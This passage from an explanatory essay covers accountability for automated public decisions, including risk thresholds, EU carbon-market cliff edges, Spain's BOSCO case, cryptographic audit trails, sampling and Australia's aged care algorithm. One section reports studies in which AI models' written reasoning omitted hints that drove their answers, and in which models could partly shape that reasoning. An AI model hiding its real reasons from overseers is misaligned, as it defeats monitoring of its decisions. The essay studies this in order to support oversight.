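L(λ̂) is the loss on the next case and E denotes the expected value, so the office should miss no more than 10% of overpayments on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out the assumptions behind this, except for a technical condition about continuity.

- **Exchangeable cases.** The past cases and the next one must be statistically interchangeable, so that their order carries no information. A recession, a new law or a change in claimants' behaviour can break this assumption.
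- **A bounded loss.** There must be a limit to how bad the result of one case can be.
- **A monotone loss.** Making the setting more cautious must never increase the loss in any case.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of past cases that the office might have drawn. With one set of 200 claims, the true rate of missed overpayments could easily be between about 6% and 14%. A larger set would narrow that range, but the rate among seasonal workers could still be much higher.

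The third assumption excludes some obvious targets, such as the share of each day's demands that are wrong. Suppose the program sends ten demands and one is wrong, a rate of 10%. If a stricter threshold removes five of the right demands, one of the remaining five is wrong and the rate rises to 20%. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that when a stricter threshold can raise the loss, the method can exceed the tolerated rate by almost any amount up to the maximum loss.

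One repair is to treat each setting as if it were as bad as the worst of all the more cautious settings. This restores the guarantee, as *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains, but it can make the system far too cautious if the original loss rises and falls a lot. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relies instead on stability, which roughly means that adding one case has little effect on the loss at the chosen setting. Monotone losses guarantee stability, but it is also possible with other losses.

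A more basic difficulty is that the method controls only the error people choose to limit. If the benefit office limits missed overpayments to 10%, it gets the low threshold, at which it catches 90% of overpayments and sends 4,900 wrong demands. The guarantee would hold, but the office would do more harm than if it had no program at all. If the office instead limited wrong demands to 0.1% of correct claims, it could expect no more than 98 a year, but it would miss most overpayments. Choosing between these limits requires the same value judgement as choosing the costs.

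### Cliff edges in the EU carbon market

A threshold can also change the behaviour of people who know where it is. Someone at the fruit picker's earnings limit of 500 a month, for example, has a good reason to turn down an extra hour's work, because at 501 they would lose the whole benefit, a sudden change known as a cliff edge.

Companies in the European Union's carbon market must surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and governments auction many of the allowances. An automatic rule called the market stability reserve adjusts the number auctioned according to how many are in circulation. If there are more than 833 million in circulation, the reserve holds some back from auction over the 12 months from September. If there are fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million, according to CE Delft's *Revision of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* (2026). The reserve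 took in 2.7 billion allowances between 2019 and the end of 2024, by the European Commission's count.

Before a 2023 reform, the reserve took 24% of all allowances in circulation once the total passed the upper limit of 833 million. A difference of one allowance could therefore change the next auctions by about 200 million allowances. The reform kept the 24% rate until 2030 (Europex, *Market Stability Reserve*) but changed the formula just above the limit. When the total is between 833 million and 1,096 million, the reserve now takes only the excess over 833 million, and above that range it still takes 24% of the total (Carbon Market Watch, 2026).

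| Allowances in circulation | Held back under the old formula | Held back under the 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 832 million | 0 | 0 |
| 834 million | 200 million | 1 million |
| 900 million | 216 million | 67 million |
| 1,000 million | 240 million | 167 million |
| 1,096 million | 263 million | 263 million |
| 1,200 million | 288 million | 288 million |

The formulas give the same result at 1,096 million, so there is no jump there either. But between 833 million and 1,096 million, each additional allowance in circulation removes one allowance from later auctions, compared with about a quarter of an allowance above that range.

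The old formula would have rewarded anyone who could push the total across the limit. Companies could have done this by cancelling allowances they owned, though not by trading them, because a traded allowance stays in circulation. If the total had been one million over the limit, steelmakers could have cancelled slightly more than a million allowances and kept about 200 million in the auctions. They might easily have recovered the cost through lower prices for the other allowances they needed.

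That example is hypothetical, and officials have worried more about uncertainty than manipulation. When the total is close to a cliff-edge threshold, traders can't tell whether a large number of allowances is about to disappear. The EU is setting up a second carbon market, for buildings and road transport. In June 2026, its negotiators agreed that this market's reserve would release allowances gradually when fewer than 260 million were in circulation. Enerdata reported that the aim was to prevent uncertainty from a "threshold effect". Under the Council of the EU's text, the release takes account of how far the total has fallen below 260 million.

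In the main market, the release still jumps from nothing to 100 million allowances when the total in circulation falls below 400 million. On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed smoothing this jump too, according to ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026). From 2028, the reserve would release the difference between 400 million and the total in circulation, up to 100 million. The proposal would also halve the intake rate to 12% and end the upper sliding range at 947 million, where both intake formulas give about 114 million.

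From 2029 all these limits would fall by 4% a year, because fixed limits become less suitable as the market shrinks. The Commission also wants to change how it counts allowances in circulation, which would lower the 2027 total by about 173 million. Changing the count can put the total on the other side of a limit, just as changing the limit can, but outsiders are less likely to notice it. EU leaders hope for an agreement by the end of March 2027. Until a new law takes effect, the 24% rate and the limits of 400, 833 and 1,096 million still apply.

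Another rule also uses the figure of 400 million, but applies it to allowances inside the reserve, cancelling any above that number each year. The Commission proposed ending these cancellations as part of the response to high energy prices, while Parliament voted to keep them with a limit of 650 million (The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul*). On 20 October 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed on 700 million, which both institutions still had to confirm, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*. The deal does not change the limits for taking in and releasing allowances.

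The benefit office can add a step between taking no action and demanding money. The program could ask for a payslip at a fairly low score and demand money only at a much higher one. A person who owes nothing would then have a chance to prove it before receiving a demand.

Gaming is harder to prevent. If the office ignores any gap of less than 50 a month between reported and actual earnings, some claimants will learn to underreport by 49. Keeping the limit secret would make this harder, but it would stop outsiders from checking whether the office applied the limit correctly. Checking a random sample of claims with gaps below the limit would discourage gaming without secrecy, and would also show how many overpayments the program was missing.

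## Checking that the system does what it was told

A random sample of claims can show how often the benefit office's program is wrong. Auditors need a different method to check whether the program applies the right rule, and another to check whether the office used that program at all.

| Question | Method | Who can use it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code match the mandate? | Compare the code with the law and run test cases | Anyone who has the code and can read it | Whether the office ran this code, or gave it correct data |
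| Did that code produce this decision? | Logs, version records and cryptographic proofs | Auditors and courts, and claimants too if there is a proof | Whether the rule is lawful or the data are true |
| Are the results good enough? | Check a random sample of decisions against independent evidence | An auditor with access to case files | Why errors happen, or how common they are in a small group |

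A system can do what it was told even when its instructions are unlawful. Perfect records would have shown that Robodebt's program produced each of its debts, although the rule behind them was unlawful.

### The BOSCO case

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, and since late 2017 suppliers have used a government program called BOSCO to check who qualifies. The supplier enters the details of the applicant and their household, and BOSCO reports that the applicant qualifies, that they don't, or that it could not complete the check. The supplier has to follow the result. According to the Spanish Supreme Court's judgment on the program, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), BOSCO gives no reasons when it finds that someone doesn't qualify.

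In September 2018 Civio, a non-profit that monitors Spanish public institutions, asked the ministry for BOSCO's specification, test results and source code. The ministry did not reply. Spain's transparency council later ordered it to release everything except the code, which the council considered protected by intellectual property. The ministry handed over a description of what the program does and a list of possible applicant situations with the result for each.

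Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* says the organisation revealed in 2019 that errors in BOSCO were keeping eligible people from getting the discount. In court, Civio said that the program had refused widows and had asked large families for a form of consent the rules did not require. The first court said in 2021 that the documents showed how BOSCO worked and that it worked correctly. It added that applicants could still send in their papers when the program could not complete a check. A second court also ruled against Civio in 2024.

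The Tribunal Supremo overturned both decisions on 11 September 2025 and ordered the government to give Civio the code. It held that a description of the program was not enough to check exactly whether its instructions followed the regulations. It also noted that no independent authority supervised such programs and that an automatic program multiplies its errors. The court did not decide whether BOSCO had wrongly refused anyone, but Civio could use the code to investigate.

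The court was right about the description, which records what the developers meant the program to do. If the code departs from that, a checker can find the mistake only in the code or its results. Test cases help, but 20 yes-or-no facts about a household can combine in more than a million ways, and developers test only the combinations they think of. In Robodebt, by contrast, the error was in the specification, so an honest description would have been enough to expose it. A checker needs both the description and the code, preferably side by side as in Catala.

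### Security, trade secrets and gaming

The government's technical experts argued that an attacker could study BOSCO's code, find an unknown flaw and use it to reach connected databases, which hold tax records and show who is disabled or has suffered gender-based violence. The Tribunal Supremo could not reopen the lower courts' finding that the risk was real. But it said that releasing any program's code carries a similar risk, so if that were enough to block release, nobody could ever obtain a program's code. It added that outside reviewers may find flaws early enough to fix them, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

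Outside review improves security only if someone competent examines the code and the office then fixes the problems they find. A safer approach is to release the part of the program that applies the rules and withhold passwords and database connections. Civio had made a similar request as a fallback, asking for only the part of the code that makes the decision.

The court gave the government's intellectual property rights less weight because the state had created BOSCO itself, for a public purpose and not to compete in a market. It suggested that conditions such as a duty of confidentiality or a ban on redistribution could limit any damage. This reasoning is less helpful when a private supplier owns the program and has competitors who would like to see it. A government can avoid much of that problem by making inspection a condition of the contract. However, a watchdog bound by confidentiality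 may not be free to publish a faulty line of code that it finds.

Gaming is a minor worry for a program like BOSCO, because the conditions for the discount are already public. It is a much greater worry for a program that chooses which claims to investigate, because publishing its weights would show dishonest claimants what to avoid. Having an independent auditor inspect that kind of program is better than publishing it.

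### Linking a decision to the program that made it

Civio asked for the version of BOSCO then in use. This mattered because an office could release one version and run another. The usual safeguard is a log that records the time, data, program version and result for every decision. For an AI agent, the log would also have to record each step and the permission for it.

However, an operator can edit its own log. Hashes make this easier to detect. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Each log entry can include the hash of the entry before it, and the office can publish the latest hash every night. Anyone can then compare the log with the published hashes and detect later changes to old entries, but not entries that were false from the start.

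*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, argues that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, and that an office should be able to prove it applied one fixed rule to everybody. One tool for proving this is a cryptographic commitment, which would work as follows in the benefit office.

1. Before deciding any claims, the office adds a long random number to the program file, calculates the hash of the two together and publishes it. The random number stops outsiders from guessing at the contents and testing their guesses.
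2. For each claim, the office saves the data and the result, and gives the claimant a similar commitment to the data.
3. If someone disputes a decision, the office gives an auditor the program, the saved data and the random numbers. The auditor recalculates the hashes, checks that they match the earlier ones, and runs the program again.

The office cannot switch programs after learning who is complaining, because the new one would not match the published hash. But the auditor still has to see the program, unless the office uses a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the program matching the published hash turns this claimant's data into this result, without revealing the program.

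Many such proofs begin by translating the program into a long list of equations. For example, one equation might set the debt equal to the benefit paid minus the benefit due. Running the program gives every unknown a value, and the office encodes all these values in polynomials, which are formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 1. If every step was correct, certain polynomials will be equal.

The checker can compare the two polynomials at one random point instead of in full. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if the checker picks the point from about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, a false proof has less than one chance in 10³² of passing. The office also mixes in random values so that the answers reveal nothing about the program. In practice, the office can usually derive the test point from a hash, so it can produce the proof by itself and send it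 to the claimant as a file.

A valid proof says nothing about whether the payroll records were accurate or whether the rule was lawful.

### The cost of a proof

Proving that a calculation was done correctly takes far more computing than doing it, and the amount depends heavily on the size of the program. A fixed rule with a few dozen steps takes little computing to prove. For learned models, the published figures have fallen quickly but remain high.

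Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM (2024) could prove in under 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) had been run correctly. The proof was under 200 kilobytes. In 2025, zkGPT reported proving a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. Another 2025 system, ZKPyTorch, needed 2.2 seconds per image for VGG-16, an older image-recognition model, and 150 seconds for each token, or word fragment, that a Llama 3 language model produced.

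At 2.2 seconds per score, the benefit office could prove its 100,000 scores in about 61 hours on one machine, and its scoring model would probably be smaller than VGG-16. Proving a 400-token letter from a language model would take almost 17 hours at ZKPyTorch's speed, unless the office divided the work between machines. Newer systems may be faster. Proof systems also tend to round a model's decimal numbers, which can move a score very close to the threshold to the other side of it.

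For most public offices, publishing a hash and letting an auditor rerun disputed cases would be enough. Proofs are more useful when there is no auditor both sides trust, or when a supplier refuses to show its model to anyone.

The office also has to decide what to do when the program changes. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. If an update changed the system so much that it effectively amended the rule being applied, the agency would have to hold a new public procedure. A hash can show that the program has changed but not whether the change matters, because correcting a misspelt label and doubling every debt would both produce a new hash.

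### Sampling decisions

To find out whether the results are good enough, an auditor can draw decisions at random and check each one against evidence from outside the program, such as payslips. Suppose 1% of all decisions are wrong. The chance that a random sample of 299 contains no errors is then

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If the error rate were 1% or more, the sample would have less than a 5% chance of containing no errors. When auditors find none, they therefore say that the rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. The required sample size hardly depends on how many decisions the office makes, as long as that number is large, but it rises steeply as the tolerated error rate falls.

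| Error rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Decisions to check, all of them correct |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the auditor finds one error among the 299, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with one error found, the auditor would need a sample of 473.

The result also depends on which decisions the auditor samples. At the high threshold in the earlier example, the program was wrong about 1.3% of all claims, counting both missed overpayments and wrong demands, but 29% of its demands were wrong. An auditor who sampled from all claims would find the program quite accurate, but would quickly discover the problem by sampling only demands.

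The calculation is invalid if the sample isn't random. Files that are easy to find may come from people with steady jobs and tidy records, and a sample of complaints leaves out everyone who didn't complain. The office could also discard a sample that contains errors and draw another. With a true error rate of 1%, it would have about an even chance of getting a sample with no errors within 14 attempts.

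Commitments can prevent this. The office commits to a secret number in advance, then combines it with a number it cannot control, such as the result of a later public lottery draw. The combined number determines the sample. Kroll and colleagues discussed similar methods for the US visa lottery. In 2011 the State Department had to cancel that lottery's results because, due to a programming error, about 90% of the winners had come from the first two days of applications.

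Even a properly random sample can miss a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 2% of the benefit office's decisions concern seasonal workers, and the program gets 30% of those wrong but makes no other mistakes. Its overall error rate is 0.6%, so the auditor's claim that the rate is below 1% would be true. A sample of 299 would include about six seasonal workers and would contain no errors about one time in six. Six correct decisions would rule out only an error rate above 39% for that group. To learn anything useful about seasonal workers, the auditor has to draw a separate sample of them, which means knowing in advance that they might be affected.

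Auditors also miss errors. If they miss a fifth of them, a clean sample of 299 can only show that the error rate is likely below about 1.25%. They are likely to miss more if they see the program's answer before forming their own. A sample also covers only the period it came from, so an audit finished in March is weak evidence about a version installed in April.

Caputo wants US courts to base their deference to agencies on audits of the agencies' AI systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, rather than on the agencies' expertise. This could save a lot of work, since one audit may cover thousands of decisions. But a court would have to check how the auditor chose the sample, because an agency could otherwise win deference by auditing the cases in which its system does best.

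### Models without a readable rule

A judge who obtained BOSCO's code could, with an expert's help, find the line that deals with widows. A learned model may have no such line, because its code mostly multiplies and adds, and what it has learned is spread across thousands or billions of numbers. Comparing it with the mandate therefore means examining the objective and training data that people chose, and testing how the model behaves.

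In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2018) distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, which lets the public see what the government is doing, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires the government to explain why. They argue that US law doesn't require anything close to total disclosure for either kind, and that an agency can meet its duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning.

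The Spanish court found a functional explanation inadequate, but the two positions conflict less than they seem to. BOSCO applies conditions from published regulations, so inspecting its code can establish whether it follows them. For a model that estimates the risk of an overpayment, inspecting the code would establish much less, and evidence of the model's accuracy would be more useful. A seasonal worker still couldn't learn from a general explanation of how the model works whether it was wrong about people like them.

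Offices can make a learned model easier to check by placing fixed rules around it. In the benefit office, a few lines of ordinary code could enforce the ban on demands made without full payroll records, whatever score the model gives. An auditor can read those lines, and even prove mathematically that no banned demand gets past them, without understanding the model.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

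Many language models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. An auditor could read it, but it may not show how the model reached its answer, just as a justification written afterwards may not.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the remaining cases, an official reading the reasoning would have seen a plausible argument that omitted the deciding factor.

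Arcuschin and colleagues found much lower rates of unfaithful reasoning in 2025 without using hints. They asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether place A is further south than place B and then whether B is further south than A, and looked for models that gave the same answer to both and justified each. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks unreliable in the experiment with hints and almost perfect in this one, because the hints gave it something to leave out, while the paired questions detected only reasoning that contradicted itself.

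The difficulty of the task also matters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with clues that took work to use, and found that the models nearly always revealed them in their reasoning. This is encouraging for complicated cases, where a model has to write out its steps to reach the answer, but less so for a claim it could decide without writing them out, perhaps from a foreign-sounding name.

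In a 2026 study, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues told models to control how they wrote, for example by avoiding a particular word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% in its final answer. If that holds for newer models, an office should save the reasoning as well as the finished letter, because the letter is easier for the model to shape. The reasoning may still be incomplete, even if the model has little control over how it is written.

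A better test is to change the suspected factor and run the case again. If a claim's result changes when only the claimant's name does, the name affected the result, whatever reasons the model gave. To rerun the case, the auditor needs the exact version and data from the log. The auditor should also run each variant several times, because a language model's answers can vary by chance. This method can only test factors that somebody thinks to change.

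### Finding out that a program exists

None of these checks will happen if outsiders don't know that a program is making decisions. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that were authorised to automate decisions under a total of 64 statutes. It reported poor results in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*.

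| What the agency published | Agencies |
|---|---|
| It uses automated decision-making | 4 |
| A reference to automated decisions, without confirming any use | 9 |
| Nothing about automated decisions | 10 |

The four were the tax office, Services Australia and the departments responsible for veterans and health. None made clear how it used automation in practice, and none of the 23 had published a policy on it.

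The reviewers looked for what a member of the public could learn from a fairly simple search. They did not ask the 19 agencies whether they had used their authority, and some may never have done so. The figures therefore do not mean that these agencies were hiding something. In at least one case, though, the lack of disclosure was misleading. A regulator's website said that it did not use AI in its decisions without human oversight, yet OAIC found outside evidence that the regulator automatically calculated the fees it charged.

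That example shows the weakness of registers that cover only AI. Caputo reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory updated in April 2026 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Such an inventory could easily omit a program that divides annual income by 26. OAIC therefore recommended that agencies disclose every type of automated decision-making, from simple calculators to machine learning, and list the decisions involved.

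Australia is starting to turn this advice into rules. The commissioner's draft guidelines on freedom of information refer to the recommendations, according to the Law Council of Australia's *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines*. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will also require agencies and many companies to state in their privacy policies when a program makes, or substantially shapes, decisions that significantly affect people, as Mondaq explains. The policies will have to list the kinds of decision and personal information involved, but they could still leave out the rule the program applies.

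## Assigning responsibility and the power to override

A claimant who reads an office's policy may learn that a program made a decision, but not who has to explain the decision or who can change it. The office should decide both before it starts using the program, because after a mistake everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

### Who answers to whom

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court or auditor. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Central bankers answer to ministers and MPs in roughly this way, though the consequences are usually mild.

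An office that only publishes an annual report is not accountable in this sense, because readers can't question it. A full map for the benefit office might look like this.

| Who | What they answer for | To whom | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature and minister | The objective, the limits and whether they are lawful | Voters, parliament and the courts | Losing office, or a ruling against the scheme |
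| Head of the office | Choosing, testing and monitoring the program, and giving reviewers enough time | The minister, auditors and the courts | Dismissal, or an order to repay claimants |
| Supplier | Meeting the specification and disclosing known faults | The office, under the contract | Damages, or loss of the contract |
| Official who signs a demand | Checking that case properly with the evidence available | A supervisor | Retraining or discipline |

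Suppose the fruit picker receives a demand based on his average annual income. The supplier says the program met its specification, and the head of the office says the minister approved the method. The minister says the department never mentioned a legal problem, and the official says the screen showed a debt. All four statements could be true. Political scientists call this difficulty in assigning responsibility the problem of many hands.

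Bovens discusses several responses to it, including holding the whole organisation responsible, holding the person at the top responsible, and judging each person by their own contribution. Holding the person at the top responsible is the most useful for the fruit picker, because he has no contract with the supplier and can't see inside the office. The head of the office should answer to him for the whole result and then pursue the supplier separately. That only works if the contract gives the office access to the supplier's records.

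### Blame for the person nearest the machine

When responsibility hasn't been clearly assigned, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest when things went wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator similarly absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

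One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light went out when a valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed the valve had closed. It was stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors more than the misleading light. Elish studied a few famous accidents, which is enough to identify this pattern but not to show how common it is.

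In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Responsibility for the death was not clear-cut. The driver had done something wrong, but Uber had given one person a job that people are known to do badly, because they tend to stop paying attention when a car drives itself. Federal investigators criticised the driver, but also found that Uber supervised its drivers poorly and did little about this tendency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

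An official who signs 200 demands a day is in a similar position. Because they signed, it is easy to say that a person decided, and they are the obvious one to blame.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Governments nevertheless rely heavily on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee public algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Green also reviewed studies of how people work with algorithms and concluded that the vast majority suggest people can't reliably provide this oversight. He adds that the policies can make matters worse by reassuring the public about a bad system and letting agencies and suppliers shift blame to junior staff.

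Some of the clearest evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, comes from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

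Training people to use AI may not stop its errors from misleading them. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from a language model on six written cases. All the doctors had received 20 hours of training in using AI. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73% on average, against 85% for those whose advice had no errors.

Reviewers also reject good advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information it did not have. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in an experiment with radiologists reading chest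 X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. Showing them the patient's clinical history did help.

Other studies are more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm's prediction no more closely than the same prediction from a human expert. In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the child welfare model to show some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the model when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff could also see the details of the call, which the fault didn't affect.

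Green's conclusion is therefore a little too sweeping. Reviewers who have only the information the program used add little and may make mistakes of their own. They are more useful when they have a separate source of information, as the Allegheny staff and the best bail judges did.

### What a reviewer needs

How much a reviewer can help also depends on how often the program is wrong. Let *e* be the share of its results that are wrong, *r* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *q* the share of right results that reviewers change to wrong ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, review helps only if

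r × e > q × (1 − e)

Suppose reviewers correct half of the wrong results. If the program is wrong 2% of the time, they do more harm than good if they also change just over 1% of the right results to wrong ones. If it is wrong 29% of the time, like the benefit office's demands at the high threshold, they can do this to up to 20% of the right results and still help. As a program improves, its reviewers have to be more selective about which results they change.

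Reviewers need enough time to look at the evidence. The benefit office's low threshold flags 6,700 claims a year. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 2,200 hours, more than one full-time job. An office that doesn't pay for those hours will probably get reviewers who approve everything, which in the earlier example cost even more than having no reviewers.

People who review the program's decisions need information from outside it, such as payslips, and should form a view before they see its score. They need the authority to change the result, and they must be able to disagree without being punished.

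From 2014, a program used in Poland's employment offices sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The foundation attributed the low rate partly to lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. The rate could also be low because the program was usually right, but nobody could tell from the overrides alone.

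### Australia's aged care assessments

Australia removed the reviewer's authority altogether for most home care decisions. The aged care algorithm described earlier, which turns assessors' answers into one of eight funding levels, is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). A second algorithm in the tool sets each person's priority in the queue. The funding levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Being placed one level too low can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

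Under section 78 of Australia's Aged Care Act 2024, a human official called an assessment delegate decides the funding level, following criteria in the rules. Internal papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing show that it read section 81-10 of those rules as allowing only the ongoing home-care level that the algorithm produces. On that reading, the delegate cannot choose a different level. One official noted in October 2025 that the rules spell out the first two layers of the calculation but not the equations in the third, so a delegate could not have reproduced the result from the rules.

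The government decided to end overrides before its 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The publication's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* notes that guidance issued in May 2025 still allowed them. From 1 November 2025, a new manual limited them to short-term care, such as end-of-life support, and to residential care. The department's papers show that the software kept its override function, which prompts for a reason, but under the manual, assessors were not to use it to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with the assessors' employers.

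Staff could still correct a wrong answer on the form, but they could not change a funding level that looked wrong if every answer was right.

The consultancy Taylor Fry had advised the department to go more slowly. After reviewing data from 22,002 trial assessments collected in 2023, it called it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. The review did not cover whether the system was good enough to work without a person making the final decision.

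By 23 January 2026, 414 people had asked for a review and the department had resolved two, according to The Nationals' *Aged care assessment failures escalate as review requests surge*. Requests reached 989 in the first five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25, according to David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate, though publicity may have encouraged some people to request a review.

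Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* gives outcomes for most of the 606 requests the department had finalised by early June.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not stated | 65 |

Of the 224 decisions the department either upheld or changed, it changed 59%. People with a strong case are more likely to ask, so this figure can't be taken as the error rate for all results. The minister expected about half a million assessments a year, so fewer than one in 200 had led to a request. But many people who receive too little care never complain, so the true error rate could be far higher than the request rate.

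### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the government

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into the tool in April 2026 and reported on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and wrote that it "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework" it had created, as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

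The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that delegates could replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department cited its 2023 trials and more than 200,000 later assessments in its defence, but the Ombudsman replied that these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

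The department had blamed assessors for some wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. This may be partly right, since poor answers on the form produce poor results. But the assessors work for outside organisations, which won five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in December 2024, according to ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*. The Ombudsman found that the department had not enforced the quality controls in those contracts or checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. On the map of responsibility, checking the contractors is the department's job. Blaming an assessor for a result they were forbidden to change is close to what Elish describes.

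The Senate had voted on 2 July to restore overrides. The Greens, the Coalition and independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored the bill, according to The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), and the governing Labor Party voted against it. The bill would let qualified assessors change a result they judged wrong, and require decision notices to explain how the tool was used. People assessed since November 2025 could ask for a new assessment.

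The government preferred a narrower remedy. In June it created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, who can decline within months. In October it legislated an escalation pathway for complex cases, which starts on 11 January 2027. If an assessor advises that the tool is unsuitable for someone and a departmental delegate agrees, that person will get what the aged care minister, Sam Rae, called "an alternate clinically informed approach". Rae accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations but not the broad override, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026).

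A Senate committee also called for a change in the law to let clinicians override both algorithms, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. An independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of 2027.

### Binding results or overrides

The best argument for a binding result is that it treats similar cases the same way. Two assessors may judge the same person differently, and a persuasive family may persuade either of them to grant more. The bail study suggests that many overrides would make decisions worse.

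The cost of overrides also matters because funding is limited. In June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of care, and around 390,000 already had ongoing packages. If overrides raised 5% of those packages by one level, at an assumed A$10,000 each, the cost would be about A$195 million a year, and other people might have to wait longer.

Rae also argues that the new system is faster, with a median wait for an assessment of under a month compared with up to 10 months before. This compares a typical wait with one of the longest, so the real improvement is probably smaller. Faster assessments also don't require binding results, since assessors could accept most results and override a few.

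The best argument for an override is that very different cases can look alike on the form. Two people may both walk with a stick today, but one has arthritis and the other has a disease that will put her in a wheelchair by spring. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint in the Ombudsman's report from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological illness and faced a wait of 10 to 11 months. The pathway for motor neurone disease is effectively an admission that the tool missed something important about at least one group.

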